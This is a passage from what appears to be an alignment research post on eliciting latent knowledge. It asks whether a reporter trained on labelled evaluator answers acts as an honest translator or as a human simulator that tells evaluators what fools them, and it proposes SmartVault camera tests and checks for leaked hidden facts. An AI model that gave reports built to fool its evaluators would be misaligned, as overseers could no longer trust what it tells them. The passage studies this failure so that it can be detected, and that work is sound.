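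The reward rule helps explain this result. Since $s$ averages 1 in training, a model without labels gets the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it, so training does little to change its behavior. A model with labels can learn to reject wrong sums whenever the label is below 67%, where $s$ is less than 1. Training therefore already rewarded honesty for about half of the labels, and a label of 0% only extended that pattern.

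The researchers also had to know the correct sum to calculate the reward, which fooled labelers in the SmartVault couldn't do.

### Is an ideal evaluator a translator?

An honest evaluator who knew everything the world model represents would give the same answers as a direct translator. But a reporter might simulate someone who knows less, such as a careful person with more cameras. That reporter would be a human simulator that models a better-informed human, and it would have the same weakness as the imaginary cameras in Hubinger's counterexample.

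Harris and colleagues also discuss two ways a model might use the label. It might use the label to identify a real evaluator it knows about, in which case it could ignore a description that fits no real evaluator. Or it might believe what the label says about how its answer will be judged. They expect some of both, but say the risk that a model might ignore the description deserves more attention. Even a model that fully believed the label would have to decide what an ideal evaluator knows. Their experiments don't test this, because everything an ideal evaluator needs to know about a one-digit sum is in the prompt.

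Researchers could run a test in a simulated vault, where they would have a record of the diamond's real location. They would train a reporter on answers, including mistaken ones, from evaluators with one, two or four cameras, and label each answer with the number of cameras. Then they would ask the reporter how an evaluator who can't be fooled would answer. The cases below assume that the world model represents every theft, which the researchers would have to check separately.

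| Test episode | Direct translator | Better-informed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, and every camera shows the diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A theft that fools four cameras, but not a fifth | Gone | Gone, if it imagines a fifth |
| A theft that would fool any number of cameras | Gone | Safe |

The episodes without a theft are necessary because the reporter might learn to report more thefts as the number of cameras rises, including thefts that never happened.

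A simulator could also pass by accident if it used information that the evaluator can't see. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that models playing a character often use facts that the character couldn't know. Asking a model to list what the character can perceive before answering helps only if the list is right, and in 39–93% of cases, six models listed speech as heard when the character hadn't heard it. A more reliable fix was to rewrite the scene so that each hidden event was replaced with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". This stopped the models from using the hidden facts and barely affected their use of facts that the character did know.

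Researchers could check for such leaks by asking the same reporter what the one-camera evaluator would say about each theft in the table. If the reporter mentions a theft that this evaluator couldn't have noticed, its correct answer for the ideal evaluator may also be a leak. The evidence for translation would be much better if the reporter reproduced the one-camera evaluator's mistake but still reported the theft when asked for the ideal evaluator's answer.
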